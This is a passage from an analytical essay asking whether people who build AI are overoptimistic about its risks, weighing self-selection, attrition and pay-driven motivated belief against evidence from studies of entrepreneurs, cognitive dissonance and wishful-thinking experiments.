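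The second reason is that people neglect the selection. An engineer who wants to know how ventures like hers turn out will look at companies that exist. She won't see the ones that nobody founded because everyone who considered the idea thought it was hopeless. Correcting for the selection is also difficult. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier draft of Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's paper, says the full calculation would typically be infeasible, since people have limited mental computing power and the value of a real project is seldom a single number.

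Experience may not correct the optimism of joiners who simply overestimated by chance, because people with differing priors don't necessarily learn much from results. Van den Steen's *Skill or Luck?* (2002) shows why such people, even if they are rational, tend to attribute their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck. His *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* (2010) finds that they also tend to overestimate how precise their estimates are, and that this often gets worse as they receive more data. So an engineer who is still hopeful after five years at an AI company could have made an honest mistake at the start, and her persistence alone doesn't show that she has a hopeful temperament or that her shares are affecting her judgment.

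### Filters after the first choice

People who want to build AI also need someone to fund their company or hire them. Investors tend to like founders who sound confident. A founder needs only one investor to say yes, so the winner's curse applies again, and the money comes from whichever investor was most hopeful about the idea.

In a 1987 paper, *The People Make the Place*, the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model. An organisation attracts people who resemble its members, selects the applicants who fit, and loses those who turn out not to, so its members become more alike over time. Schneider was writing about the kinds of people in an organisation, not their forecasts about technology, but the same three steps can also make their beliefs more alike.

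In the worked example, the engineers who want to join average 70.5. If companies hire only those above 70, perhaps because enthusiasm comes across well in interviews, the average rises to 79. If the least hopeful quarter of the new staff then leave, it rises to 81. The later filters add much less than the first because the people who apply already think alike. Real hiring would add even less, since managers can't see an applicant's estimate directly and mostly judge whether she can do the job.

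Departures matter more when something goes wrong. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) compares a group to a cloud of trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape with more than their share of the energy, so the rest are colder on average. Likewise, when a group gets bad news, the more sceptical members leave first, so those who remain are more committed on average than the group was before.

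Suppose half of a company's staff put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and the other half at 60, for an average of 70. An alarming incident lowers everyone's estimate by 5 points, and the less hopeful half, now at 55, resign. The average among the remaining staff is 75, higher than the company's average before the incident, even though everyone has become less optimistic.

An outsider who saw only the two averages might conclude that the staff had explained the incident away to protect their shares.

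Yudkowsky's own evidence is anecdotal. He recalls a mailing list that moved well to the left after a few left-wing members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit. He also suggests that the remaining members of a group may become more extreme because they now hear only one side. In that case, colleagues would be changing each other's minds, which is a different effect from sorting.

### Who would choose to build AI?

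People who think powerful AI is a century away have little reason to spend a career on it, and people who think it will almost certainly end in disaster have a strong reason not to. So sorting should favour people who expect powerful AI soon and think it manageable. In interviews by Field and colleagues, staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, which fits the first part of this prediction. The second part doesn't fit very well, because the academics were, if anything, less worried than the company staff.

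This may be because a person can be pessimistic about AI and still have a reason to build it. In the worked example, people join if they think AI will probably turn out well. But an engineer who is sure that others will build it anyway doesn't prevent a disaster by refusing to join. She may join if she thinks her company would raise the chance of a good outcome from 20 percent to 22 percent. In that case, sorting selects people who are optimistic about the difference their company would make, including some who are quite frightened of AI.

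The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an example from before AI. Bostrom and colleagues recount how he realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He never thought the bomb was safe, but he overestimated how much better it would be if his own side had it.

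If Anyone Builds It applies the sorting argument to the founders of AI companies. It says that people who overestimate their chances are more likely to start a bold company, and that AI is unusual in this respect only because of the consequences of failure. It adds that some people did worry in 2015 that keeping a superintelligence under control might be as hard as launching a rocket, but that "none of them founded OpenAI."

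The best evidence that sorting doesn't keep out everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous comes from three founders of AI companies cited on the same page. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the probability of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Elon Musk had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He said in 2025 that he had held back until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch.

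*If Anyone Builds It* replies that such leaders may not deeply believe what they say. It suggests that a talented executive in 2015 could probably win attention and tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, because some funders sincerely thought it was. The book reports conversations with many of the leaders before the companies existed, so its account may rest on knowledge that outsiders lack. But the reply makes the theory very hard to refute. If we assume that a founder who says AI may kill everybody doesn't feel it, he confirms the theory just as a founder who says AI is safe does.

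The page also says that the people who started AI companies had found a way to convince themselves that everything would be fine. This differs from sorting, in which founders are already optimistic and have no need to convince themselves. If they wanted to build AI and talked themselves into thinking it was safe, their belief was motivated, even if no salary was involved yet.

Sorting can also produce critics who are too pessimistic. People who devote their careers to warning about AI are mostly those whose estimates of the danger were high. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book that the website accompanies, is among the most pessimistic of them. We therefore have reason to expect errors in both groups, but we can't tell from sorting alone which group is closer to the truth.

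It also treats differences between people's estimates as noise, though some come from knowledge. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and his co-authors, points out that they concede the historical record doesn't clearly support holding back whenever others disagree. A person who goes ahead alone sometimes understands the matter best. If an engineer's estimate is 30 points above average because she has seen an experiment the others haven't, she has no reason to lower it most of the way to the average, and sorting will have put a well-informed person in the job.

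## Are entrepreneurs optimists before they start?

Entrepreneurs are a good test of self-selection because one long-running survey recorded what employees expected years before some of them went into business for themselves. Those who later did so were already a little too hopeful compared with other employees, and people who run their own business seem to be more hopeful still. Depending on the calculation, a third, two thirds or all of the gap between business owners and employees existed before the owners started.

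### What founders think of their own odds

The best-known evidence is a 1988 survey of 2,994 new business owners by Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg. Of these owners, 81 percent put their own chance of success at 70 percent or better, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39 percent thought a business like theirs had odds that good. The owners' average estimate of their own chances must have been at least 67 percent, even if the 19 percent who gave lower odds all put theirs at zero. *Optimism and Entrepreneurship* (Kappes and Sharot, 2015) reports much lower survival rates, with about half of all startups failing within four years and only about a quarter surviving ten.

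That comparison is loose, because the owners may not have had four or ten years in mind. The survey's stronger evidence is that owners whose qualifications and type of business gave them poor prospects were as optimistic as owners with good prospects. If their confidence had come from knowledge of their own business, the owners with good prospects should have been more confident.

Later research compared entrepreneurs' forecasts with what happened. According to Kappes and Sharot, Gavin Cassar found in 2010 that 62 percent of new entrepreneurs overestimated their first year's sales. He also found that 81 percent expected to get their business running, but only 48 percent managed to.

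These studies don't show that founders were optimists before they started. Everyone in them had already started a business or was trying to, and someone who has just put her savings into a shop has a new reason to believe in it. We also need to know how hopeful other people are, because most people overrate themselves. In one survey, a quarter of respondents placed themselves in the top 1 percent for getting along with others.

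Some researchers have therefore compared entrepreneurs with people in other jobs. Manju Puri and David Robinson found American entrepreneurs more optimistic than people with similar finances and education. They measured optimism by how long people expected to live, though entrepreneurs may in fact live longer. Lowell Busenitz and Jay Barney compared founders with managers at large companies and found the founders more overconfident. They asked for facts such as the length of the Nile and counted how often the correct answer fell outside the range a person had given. This measures excessive certainty rather than optimism, since a person can be too certain that things will go badly.

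These comparisons have the same weakness as a one-time survey of AI builders. They can't show whether the entrepreneurs were this optimistic before they had a business.

### Forgetting who else has entered

Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) used an experiment to test what draws people into a competition. Participants chose whether to enter a market that had room for only a limited number of profitable competitors. Entrants' ranks depended on chance in some rounds and on skill in others. More people entered when skill counted, and they made less money as a result. The increase in entry was largest among volunteers who had signed up knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that the other participants in their sessions had signed up knowing the same thing.

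This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a woman knows more about sport than 80 percent of the public, so she volunteers for a sports quiz. If everyone who volunteers is in the top 30 percent, only a third of her rivals know less than she does. She is right about her own knowledge, but she has compared herself with the public instead of the other volunteers. An AI founder who rightly thinks his team is much better than most engineers could make the same mistake.

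But the effect depends on how hard the task is. Kappes and Sharot describe an experiment by Don Moore and Daylian Cain in which too many people entered when the task was easy and too few when it was difficult. People who struggle with a task notice their own trouble and forget that others struggle too. Building the most advanced AI is one of the most difficult businesses, so this finding would predict too few entrants, or at least founders who don't overrate themselves against their rivals. Neither experiment, though, measured beliefs about a risk that all the competitors share.

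### Following people into self-employment

Testing whether optimism comes first requires measuring it in people who don't yet have a business. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Entrepreneurship*, did this with the British Household Panel Survey, a yearly survey of the same people from 1991 to 2008 that began with about 12,000 people in 5,000 households.

Every year the interviewers asked people whether they were financially better off, worse off or about the same compared with a year earlier, and which they expected to be a year later. Dawson and colleagues scored "better" as 1, "the same" as 0 and "worse" as −1. They calculated each person's error by subtracting the following year's report from the forecast. A woman who expected to be better off and then reported being worse off had an error of $1-(-1)=2$. A positive average means that a group was too hopeful.

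They used 62,202 of these pairs, divided by what the person was doing at the time of the forecast:

| Situation at the time of the forecast | Forecasts | Expected to be better off | Average error | Extra optimism after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, never self-employed | 51,999 | 34.0% | 0.138 | (baseline) |
| Employee, self-employed later on | 3,700 | 41.8% | 0.216 | +3.6 points |
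| Employee, self-employed within a year | 876 | 42.8% | 0.225 | +5.9 points |
| Established self-employed | 2,911 | 41.1% | 0.254 | +11.2 points |
| Self-employed, employee within a year | 614 | 43.3% | 0.160 | +7.5 points |
| Employee, self-employed in the past | 2,102 | 35.1% | 0.171 | +4.6 points |

All six groups were too hopeful, mostly because too few people expected a bad year. Among employees who never became self-employed, 10 percent expected to be worse off and 23 percent were. Among the established self-employed, 6 percent expected to be worse off and 22 percent were. Too many of the established self-employed also expected a good year, since 41 percent thought they would be better off and only 31 percent were.

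The main result, in the last column, is that employees who would later work for themselves were 3.6 percentage points more likely to expect their finances to improve than employees who never would. Dawson and colleagues first predicted how each person's finances would turn out, using factors such as age, work status and how the previous year had gone. They then compared people's own forecasts among those with the same predicted outcome, also allowing for sex, marriage and education.

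This could be true even if nobody was an optimist, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose there are two equally common types of worker, and workers don't know which type they are. One type earns 100 as an employee and the other earns 50, but either would earn 60 working alone. Everyone reasonably expects to earn 75 as an employee, so they all take jobs. The workers who turn out to earn 50 then leave to work for themselves. Looking back, we would find that the future self-employed had overestimated their pay by 25 and that everyone else had underestimated theirs by 25. We would mistake this for optimism among the future self-employed, although everyone had reasoned correctly and those who left did so because their pay was lower than they expected.

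The British data don't entirely rule this out, because the people who later left their jobs did have somewhat worse financial results than those who stayed. But everyone in the example makes the same forecast, whereas the future self-employed in the survey were about 3 points more likely to expect an improvement, even without adjusting for predicted outcomes.

In a second check, employees who said they would like to start a business in the next 12 months were 5.8 points more likely than other employees to expect an improvement. They stated this wish in the same interview as the forecast, so later disappointment can't have prompted it. But some of them may have expected the improvement to come from the business, so I would give more weight to the 3.6 points, which come from people who remained employees for at least another year.

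These future entrepreneurs were too optimistic about their finances while they were still employees, years before they started a business. An honest overestimate of one venture can lead someone to found it, but it wouldn't explain that earlier optimism, so the result is evidence of a hopeful temperament. The effect is small. Among 100 future entrepreneurs, three or four more would expect a better year than among 100 similar lifelong employees.

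### How much of the gap was there beforehand?

On the adjusted figures, the established self-employed are 11.2 points more optimistic than people who never leave employment, and future entrepreneurs are 3.6 points more optimistic. The share of the gap that existed beforehand is then

$$\frac{3.6}{11.2} \approx 32\%$$

The average errors put it much higher:

$$\frac{0.216-0.138}{0.254-0.138} = \frac{0.078}{0.116} \approx 67\%$$

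Future entrepreneurs are younger than the established self-employed (35 on average, against 44), and people's forecasts become less hopeful with age. But the age difference isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because adjusting the errors for age and the other characteristics lowers the share only to 64 percent.

The bigger reason is that the errors fully reflect what happened to people's finances, whereas the adjusted figures depend mostly on the forecasts. Future entrepreneurs did slightly worse financially than similar people who stayed employees, which makes their errors larger, while the established self-employed did slightly better, which makes their errors smaller.

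Dawson and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures because an error can mislead when people have only three answers to choose from. Suppose a man has a 40 percent chance of being better off, a 30 percent chance of staying the same and a 30 percent chance of being worse off. "Better" is his most likely outcome and so his most sensible answer, but his error will average 0.9, and we would call him an optimist.

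A third calculation in their appendix compares the results of people who made the same forecast. Among them, future entrepreneurs did worse than lifelong employees, but the established self-employed did not do detectably worse. Taken at face value, this would mean that all of the extra optimism existed before people became self-employed. They consider this method less reliable because it can miss optimism altogether when forecasts have little connection with results, but they concede that the evidence for a change on entering self-employment is weaker than the evidence that optimism came first.

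Attrition alone could also have raised the average among the established self-employed. About 30 percent of those who start give up within a year, while the established group in the table had already lasted at least a year and would last at least one more. Comparing each person only with himself at other times avoids this problem. Dawson and colleagues report that such a comparison also points to both causes, but it too relies on forecast errors, so it can mislead in the same way they do.

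The change in optimism after people leave self-employment also fits both causes. The extra optimism is 7.5 points in the last year of self-employment and 4.6 among employees who used to be self-employed, which is close to future entrepreneurs' starting level. If running a business makes people more hopeful, we would expect that effect to wear off when they stop, while a hopeful temperament would remain. But some people probably give up a business because they have already lost hope.

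### Why the increase isn't simply a pay effect

Even if self-employment adds 7.6 points (11.2 − 3.6), we can't attribute them all to money. A self-employed person gains a financial stake, because her income is whatever the business has left after paying its bills, but she also gains several other things that could make her more hopeful.

Planning a business may make its founder more optimistic. People engaged in a complicated project tend to treat the best case as the most likely one, which psychologists call the planning fallacy, and making a detailed plan can make this worse. Cassar found that new businesses with a formal planning process had the least realistic forecasts. The founder also feels more in control because she now makes the decisions, and she may overestimate how much depends on them. Her future is less certain than it was on a salary, which can make it easier to be hopeful.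 She has also committed herself to the business, and Kappes and Sharot suggest that optimism relieves the discomfort of having taken a large risk. All of this could also happen to the founder of a charity, who owns no shares in it.

The two parts of the gap also depend on each other. David de Meza and Clive Southey argued in 1996 that optimists have a particular reason to become self-employed only if self-employment offers more scope for optimism than a job does. In a simple version of the argument,

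$$\text{expected income} = \text{true income} + \text{optimism} \times \text{scope}$$

Suppose a person would really earn £30,000 from either a job or a business, and the scope is £1,000 in the job and £4,000 in the business. Someone whose optimism is 1 expects £31,000 from the job and £34,000 from the business, a difference of £3,000. Someone whose optimism is 3 expects £33,000 and £42,000, a difference of £9,000. If the scope were the same in both, optimism wouldn't affect the choice.

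On this account, the people who start businesses are those whose optimism rises most when they run one. The 7.6 points are then the effect of self-employment on people who choose it. The effect might be much smaller for an employee who was forced into self-employment because her firm closed.

Dawson and colleagues raise the possibility that some people crave novelty, which makes them both like the idea of self-employment and underestimate risks. This would still be self-selection, and founders would already be optimists before they started, but they would have chosen the work for the excitement rather than because of their optimism.

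### Could the entrepreneurs be right?

In *The Bright but Right View?*, Bengtsson and Ekeblom (2014) object that many studies mistake good prospects for optimism. Someone who has found a promising business opportunity ought to expect a better year than her neighbours do. They therefore looked at forecasts of the Swedish economy, which no single person can influence. Their data consist of 180,814 answers to monthly surveys between 1996 and 2009, about 16 percent of them from the self-employed.

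The self-employed were more likely to say that the economy would be better in a year, and they were right more often. Bengtsson and Ekeblom conclude that the entrepreneurs' bias towards optimism was smaller than everyone else's bias towards pessimism.

I don't think the data can support this conclusion. Sweden's economy grew during most of the period, and the researchers counted "better" as correct whenever GDP had risen, so someone who always answered "better" without following the news would have scored very well. Someone who answered "about the same" before a year of ordinary growth was counted as wrong, although that is a reasonable way to describe such a year. Bengtsson and Ekeblom acknowledge that entrepreneurs would probably have been less accurate than others in a shrinking economy, and that their results make entrepreneurs more rational only in comparison with other people. They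 argue that most economies grow most of the time. That is true, but it means optimists will usually be right about GDP even if their judgment is no better than anyone else's.

The British data avoid the objection about good prospects in another way, because each forecast can be checked against the same person's later finances. Lifelong employees in Britain were too optimistic about their own finances, so if non-entrepreneurs are pessimists, they are not pessimistic about everything. The Swedish study does give a reason to be cautious about treating optimism as a single trait. People's expectations for the economy correlated at only 0.2 with their expectations for their own household, and 53 percent answered the two questions differently.

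Earnings are better evidence that the optimism is a mistake. *Curb your enthusiasm* (de Meza, Dawson and colleagues, 2019) measured people's optimism while they were still employees and their earnings after they went into business. Those with above-average optimism earned about 30 percent less than those with below-average optimism, after allowing for what they had earned as employees. Among people who remained employees, the optimists earned more.

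Sorting can explain this difference. Suppose a realist and an optimist each earn £30,000 as employees. The realist will leave only for a business that would bring in more than that. The optimist, who overestimates what every business would earn by £10,000, will leave for any that would really bring in more than £20,000, so some optimists start businesses that a realist would turn down. People who stay in their jobs never face this choice, and their high forecasts may partly reflect a promotion they have good reason to expect. Optimists might also run their businesses less well. Since nobody assigned optimism at random, we can't tell from the earnings how much of the loss comes from choosing a bad business and how much from managing a decent one badly.

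Still, the optimism probably leads fewer people to choose wrongly than a survey of business owners would suggest. A person who overrates his job and his business idea by the same amount will make the same choice as a realist, so optimism distorts the decision only if he overrates the business more than the job.

### What carries over to AI founders

The British results make it likely that people who found AI companies were already somewhat more hopeful than their colleagues, but we can't use these results to estimate how much more. The survey counts anyone self-employed, including an accountant with a small practice, and most self-employed people are not trying to transform the world. Founding an AI company is a much rarer step, so selection for optimism could be stronger. But AI founders may differ from other researchers mainly in how much they want to work on AI, in which case selection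 for optimism could be weaker.

The results apply even less directly to the engineers these founders hire. An engineer with a salary and some shares has a financial stake in the business but not an owner's control over it. If control is what makes the self-employed more hopeful, her job should affect her optimism less than self-employment would.

The evidence is also about people's own money. It might be a reason to think that an AI founder is likely to overestimate her company's revenue. It is much weaker evidence about whether she overestimates the chance that humanity will keep control of AI, because Swedes' hopes for themselves were only weakly related to their hopes for the country.

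The largest difference is that the self-employed find out every year whether their forecast was right. This feedback seems to help some of them, since Stuart Fraser and Francis Greene found that the gap in income expectations between the self-employed and employees narrows with experience. But it doesn't help reliably. In the British data, people were more optimistic after a good year, even allowing for their predicted results. Deniz Ucbasaran and colleagues also found that people who had started several businesses didn't become less optimistic after one failed.

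Even a perfectly rational founder can learn very little about the risk of a catastrophe until it happens, but she can learn about her own business from each year's results. Suppose she starts by giving a 50 percent probability to each of two views of her business. On the hopeful view, she has a 70 percent chance of being better off each year. On the other, the chance is 31 percent, the share of established self-employed people in the British survey who were better off. After one year without an improvement, she should lower the probability of the hopeful view to 30 percent, and after two, to 16 percent.

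Now suppose she is equally undecided about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years is 2 percent or 20 percent, spread evenly over the years. A year without a catastrophe is almost certain under either estimate, so it should raise her confidence in the 2 percent estimate only from 50 percent to 50.3 percent, and ten such years would raise it to 52.5 percent. If the danger comes only from systems that nobody has built yet, years without a catastrophe before those systems exist should not change her confidence at all.

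## Can pay change what a person sincerely believes?

Pay can change sincere beliefs, although experiments mostly find modest effects and sometimes none. When experimenters randomly choose who profits from an outcome, those people often come to think it more likely, even when they are also paid for accuracy. But the stakes in most of these experiments are tiny compared with an AI founder's shares, and the beliefs concern things like wheat prices and lawsuits, so it is hard to say how far the findings apply to AI builders.

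### How a wish turns into a belief

Nobody can believe something merely by choosing to. An engineer who will be rich if her company releases its next model can't just decide that the model is safe. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a conclusion look for a case that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But their wish influences which facts come to mind. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may remember more of their successes than their failures. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know.

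On this account, motivated beliefs are sincere, but evidence limits them. Few engineers could persuade themselves that a model was safe if it failed every safety test, but if it failed only one in ten, they could more easily persuade themselves that the failed test was unrealistic.

*Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 preprint, reports that participants looked more at evidence for the outcome they preferred. They still ended up no more biased than people who saw all the information at once, because their bias shrank as they searched for longer. Searching for longer therefore seems to help, but it would probably help less with the question of whether people can control future AI, since someone can read about that for years without finding anything decisive.

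In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled how workers might come to think a dangerous job is safe. According to FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), a summary of their argument for general readers, higher wages first draw workers into hazardous industries. Once there, the workers find it unpleasant to think they took a foolish risk, so they come to believe the risk is small. If someone later invents protective equipment, they may not bother to buy it.

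Strictly speaking, pay doesn't cause this change in belief. People take the job for the money, but they come to believe it is safe because it frightens them, and a volunteer doing the same work would have just as much reason to believe that.

Some evidence also suggests that workers don't simply deny danger. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor 1984) cites Viscusi's earlier finding that workers in riskier industries thought their jobs were riskier, and that those who perceived a risk earned extra pay for it. All of these workers could still have underestimated the danger. If the yearly risk of injury is 2 percent in one factory and 10 percent in another, and the workers estimate 1 and 5 percent, those in the more dangerous factory still think their jobs are riskier than the others do.

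### What a hopeful belief is worth

Economists often treat motivated belief as a trade-off between comfort and accuracy. Let $p$ be the probability of a good outcome that the evidence supports, and $b$ the probability that a person actually believes. A hopeful belief gives her comfort worth $w$ times $b$, while departing from the evidence costs her $c(b-p)^2/2$, because mistaken beliefs lead to bad decisions and large mistakes do disproportionate harm. Her net benefit is

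$$wb - \frac{c}{2}(b-p)^2$$

This is largest where one more step of optimism would add as much cost as comfort, so $w = c(b-p)$, and therefore

$$b = p + \frac{w}{c}$$

If the result is above 1, she is certain. The calculation describes where a person's belief would settle if she gave in to hope whenever doing so would do her little harm. She need not do the calculation consciously.

Suppose the evidence supports a 50 percent chance that AI turns out well, and $c$ is 10. A university professor has no shares but wants to survive, so his $w$ is 1 and he believes the chance is $0.5 + 1/10$, or 60 percent. A builder wants to survive just as much and also has shares, which raises her $w$ to 1.5, so she believes it is 65 percent. Pay accounts for only the last 5 points. A survey comparing the two would not reveal the 10 points of wishful thinking they share.

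The cost $c$ may be very low for an ordinary employee. Suppose an engineer would pay $10 million to avoid dying in an AI catastrophe. If she resigned, her company would hire somebody else, so resigning might lower the chance of a catastrophe by only one in a million. In that case, a mistaken belief that keeps her in the job costs her $10. A founder who could lower the chance by one in a hundred would lose $100,000 by making the same mistake, so on this theory he should be more careful about what he believes. But he also has far more equity, and we can't tell from the formula which difference matters more.

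That calculation includes only the engineer's own life. If she cares equally about all 8 billion people, a one-in-a-million reduction in risk is worth 8,000 lives to her on average, and being wrong matters a great deal. So the argument that being wrong matters little to an individual employee applies to people who mostly consider their own losses, but some people go into AI because they care about everyone else's.

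How much a person loses by being wrong also depends on the question. An engineer who overestimates her company's future revenue may hold her shares for too long and lose money. If she overestimates the chance that humanity will control AI, she probably won't lose anything until it is too late to correct the mistake. If both beliefs were equally comforting, we should expect more wishful thinking about safety than about revenue.

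### When denial spreads through a company

So far we have treated $w$ as fixed, but it can depend on what colleagues believe. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models people who get pleasure or anxiety from thinking about the future and who can choose how to interpret bad news. In this model, one person's denial makes others more likely to deny bad news if the denial harms them, and less likely if it helps them.

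Suppose an engineer works at an AI company whose main safety method may not work. If her colleagues admit this, they will fix it, and she will lose at most $100,000 as the shares fall. If they deny it and press on, she may lose $400,000. The truth is then more painful to think about, because the possible loss is four times as large and she can't do much to prevent it by herself. This gives her a stronger reason to join in the denial.

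The reverse happens when colleagues' excessive optimism is useful. Suppose a product is worth building, and an engineer's colleagues work harder because they slightly overestimate how well it will sell. Even if she knows the realistic forecast, she can be fairly cheerful about it because their extra work benefits her too, so she has less need to fool herself.

Bénabou argues that subordinates in hierarchies take their beliefs from their leaders. Leaders' mistakes can greatly harm subordinates, while a junior engineer's delusions hardly affect the chief executive, so leaders' realism or denial spreads to the people below them. If this is right, the chief executive's equity could affect the beliefs of employees who own none, and comparing staff who have many shares with staff who have few would underestimate the effect of pay on belief.

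This theory doesn't establish how common such denial is, but wishful thinking seems able to spread through a market. In one pair of experiments, participants traded a security whose value was the sum of two random numbers, and each trader knew only one of them. In each market, either all the traders stood to gain from a high value or all stood to gain from a low one. Individual traders bet in the direction they hoped for, and since others learned from the prices, those bets could make the others' beliefs more wishful too.

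### Does low pay change beliefs more than high pay?

The best-known experiment on pay and belief seems to contradict this. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had Stanford students spend an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually a hired undergraduate, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those paid $1 averaged +1.35, while those paid $20 averaged −0.05, about the same as the −0.45 of students who hadn't told the lie.

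Festinger and Carlsmith explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts that conflict. A student knows that the tasks were boring and that he said they were fun. If he got $20, the money explains why he said it, but if he got only $1, he has no good excuse and can feel better by deciding that the tasks were fairly interesting. They expressed the discomfort as a function of $D/(D+C)$, where $D$ stands for the thoughts that conflict with what he said and $C$ for those that justify it. For example, if $D$ is 4 and the larger payment raises $C$ from 1 to 4, the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

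Applied to AI, this would mean that high pay protects people's judgment. A highly paid engineer could say that she does the work for the money and stay as worried about AI as before, while a badly paid colleague would have to justify the work by believing in the mission.

The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had only 20 students, and Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 of their 71 participants. Seven of the 11 were from the $1 group, including two who told the woman that the experiment was really boring. People who resist like this are probably less likely to change their minds. If all 11 had rated the tasks as the unpaid students did, the gap between the $1 and $20 groups would have been 1.0 points instead of 1.4.

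Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than the payment, on the theory that having no choice is also a good excuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this version in 39 laboratories with 4,898 recruits. They asked two groups of students to write arguments for an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees. They reminded one group that it was free to refuse and simply told the other to start. A third group was also free to refuse but wrote about other policies.

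| | Support for the unpopular policy afterwards (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for it, told to start | 2.66 |
| Wrote about something else | 2.14 |

The students who heard the reminder felt freer, but they changed their minds no more than those who simply received instructions. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes anything above 0.04 in the direction the theory predicts. Vaidis and colleagues modelled their study on one that had reported a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, with ten people in each group.

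This undermines the theory behind the $1 and $20 result, because freedom to refuse was supposed to work for the same reason as low pay. It doesn't directly refute the result itself, because everyone was paid the same regardless of what they wrote. The debate continues. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) reply to their critics by pointing to small samples throughout dissonance research. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a later commentary, looks for better evidence in military conscription and fraternity hazing.

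The replication did find that writing in favour of the policy made students more supportive of it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with students who wrote about something else. They may have been reducing dissonance, or they may have convinced themselves with their own arguments. Either way, an employee of an AI company who spends her days explaining why its approach is responsible might come to believe it a little more, whatever she earns.

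Even if low pay does change beliefs more than high pay, we couldn't infer much about equity from that. A $20 bill was worth the same whether or not turning pegs was fun, so it gave the students who received it no reason to hope the task was fun. Shares are worth more if the company's technology succeeds, which gives their owner a reason to hope it will. A salary lies somewhere in between because it may stop if the company fails.

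### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, tested the effect of this kind of stake. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of what he said were wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later day. In half of the sessions, chosen at random, the students were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high; in the rest they were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. Everyone saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

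The farmers' predictions averaged £452 higher than the bakers' (standard error £123), or just under 4 percent of the range from £4,000 to £16,000. The students could earn at most £12 from the price itself.

The result is more convincing because two possible biases would have worked against it. Participants could have insured themselves by predicting the outcome they didn't want, so that they would get either the profit or the bonus. This would have narrowed the gap, and it did shrink, to £390, when Mayraz included 13 students who admitted to shading their predictions. The farmers' screen had an arrow pointing to £4,000, their production cost, while the bakers' had one pointing to £16,000, the price of their bread. If people had unthinkingly moved towards the number on the screen, the farmers would have predicted lower prices than the bakers. One weakness is that Mayraz assigned roles by session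 rather than by individual, and there were only 12 sessions, so the standard error could be somewhat too small.

Mayraz also varied the maximum accuracy bonus, which tests the formula $b = p + w/c$. A larger bonus makes being wrong more costly, so it raises $c$. In the economists' model that Mayraz tested, five times the bonus should produce a fifth of the bias:

| Maximum accuracy bonus | Gap between farmers and bakers | Gap the model predicts, starting from £298 |
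|---|---|---|
| £1 | £298 | £298 |
| £2 | about £565 | £149 |
| £5 | £645 | £60 |

The gap didn't shrink. Its apparent growth could easily be due to chance, but Mayraz could reject the predicted decline.

He therefore prefers a different theory, in which people don't weigh comfort against accuracy at all. What they want simply leaks into what they believe:

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\,e^{\psi f(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of an outcome that a person would believe if she had no stake, $q(s)$ is the probability she does believe, $f(s)$ is what the outcome is worth to her, and $\psi$ measures how prone she is to optimism. With only two outcomes, a stake multiplies the odds she gives the better one by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1.5, a belief of 50 percent becomes 60 percent, 90 percent becomes 93, and 99 percent becomes 99.3.

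On this theory, the stake has the most effect on people who are unsure. The experiment fits this, since the gap was £635 for the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 for the others. The theory is also less reassuring about AI founders than the trade-off theory. A founder whose decisions affect millions of people has far more reason to be accurate than an ordinary employee, but if wishes directly influence beliefs, that reason won't protect him from bias.

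Rewards for accuracy do sometimes reduce bias. In four other experiments, 1,116 people tried to identify patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. They were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when these were hard to make out. Higher rewards reduced this bias, but only when people could become more accurate by trying harder. Extra work can help an engineer find a bug, but it is much less clear what extra work would tell her whether people will control AI in 2040.

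### Learning one's side first

People can also come to favor a side they didn't choose. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, reports experiments in which students read the file of an injured motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a driver. Each student was assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant, and could earn a bonus by correctly predicting what a judge had awarded. Those playing the plaintiff predicted higher awards than those playing the defendant.

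The size of the gap depended on when the students learned which side they were on. When they knew before reading the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants did. When they found out only after reading it, the gap was about $7,000, and 6 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of pairs who had known from the start.

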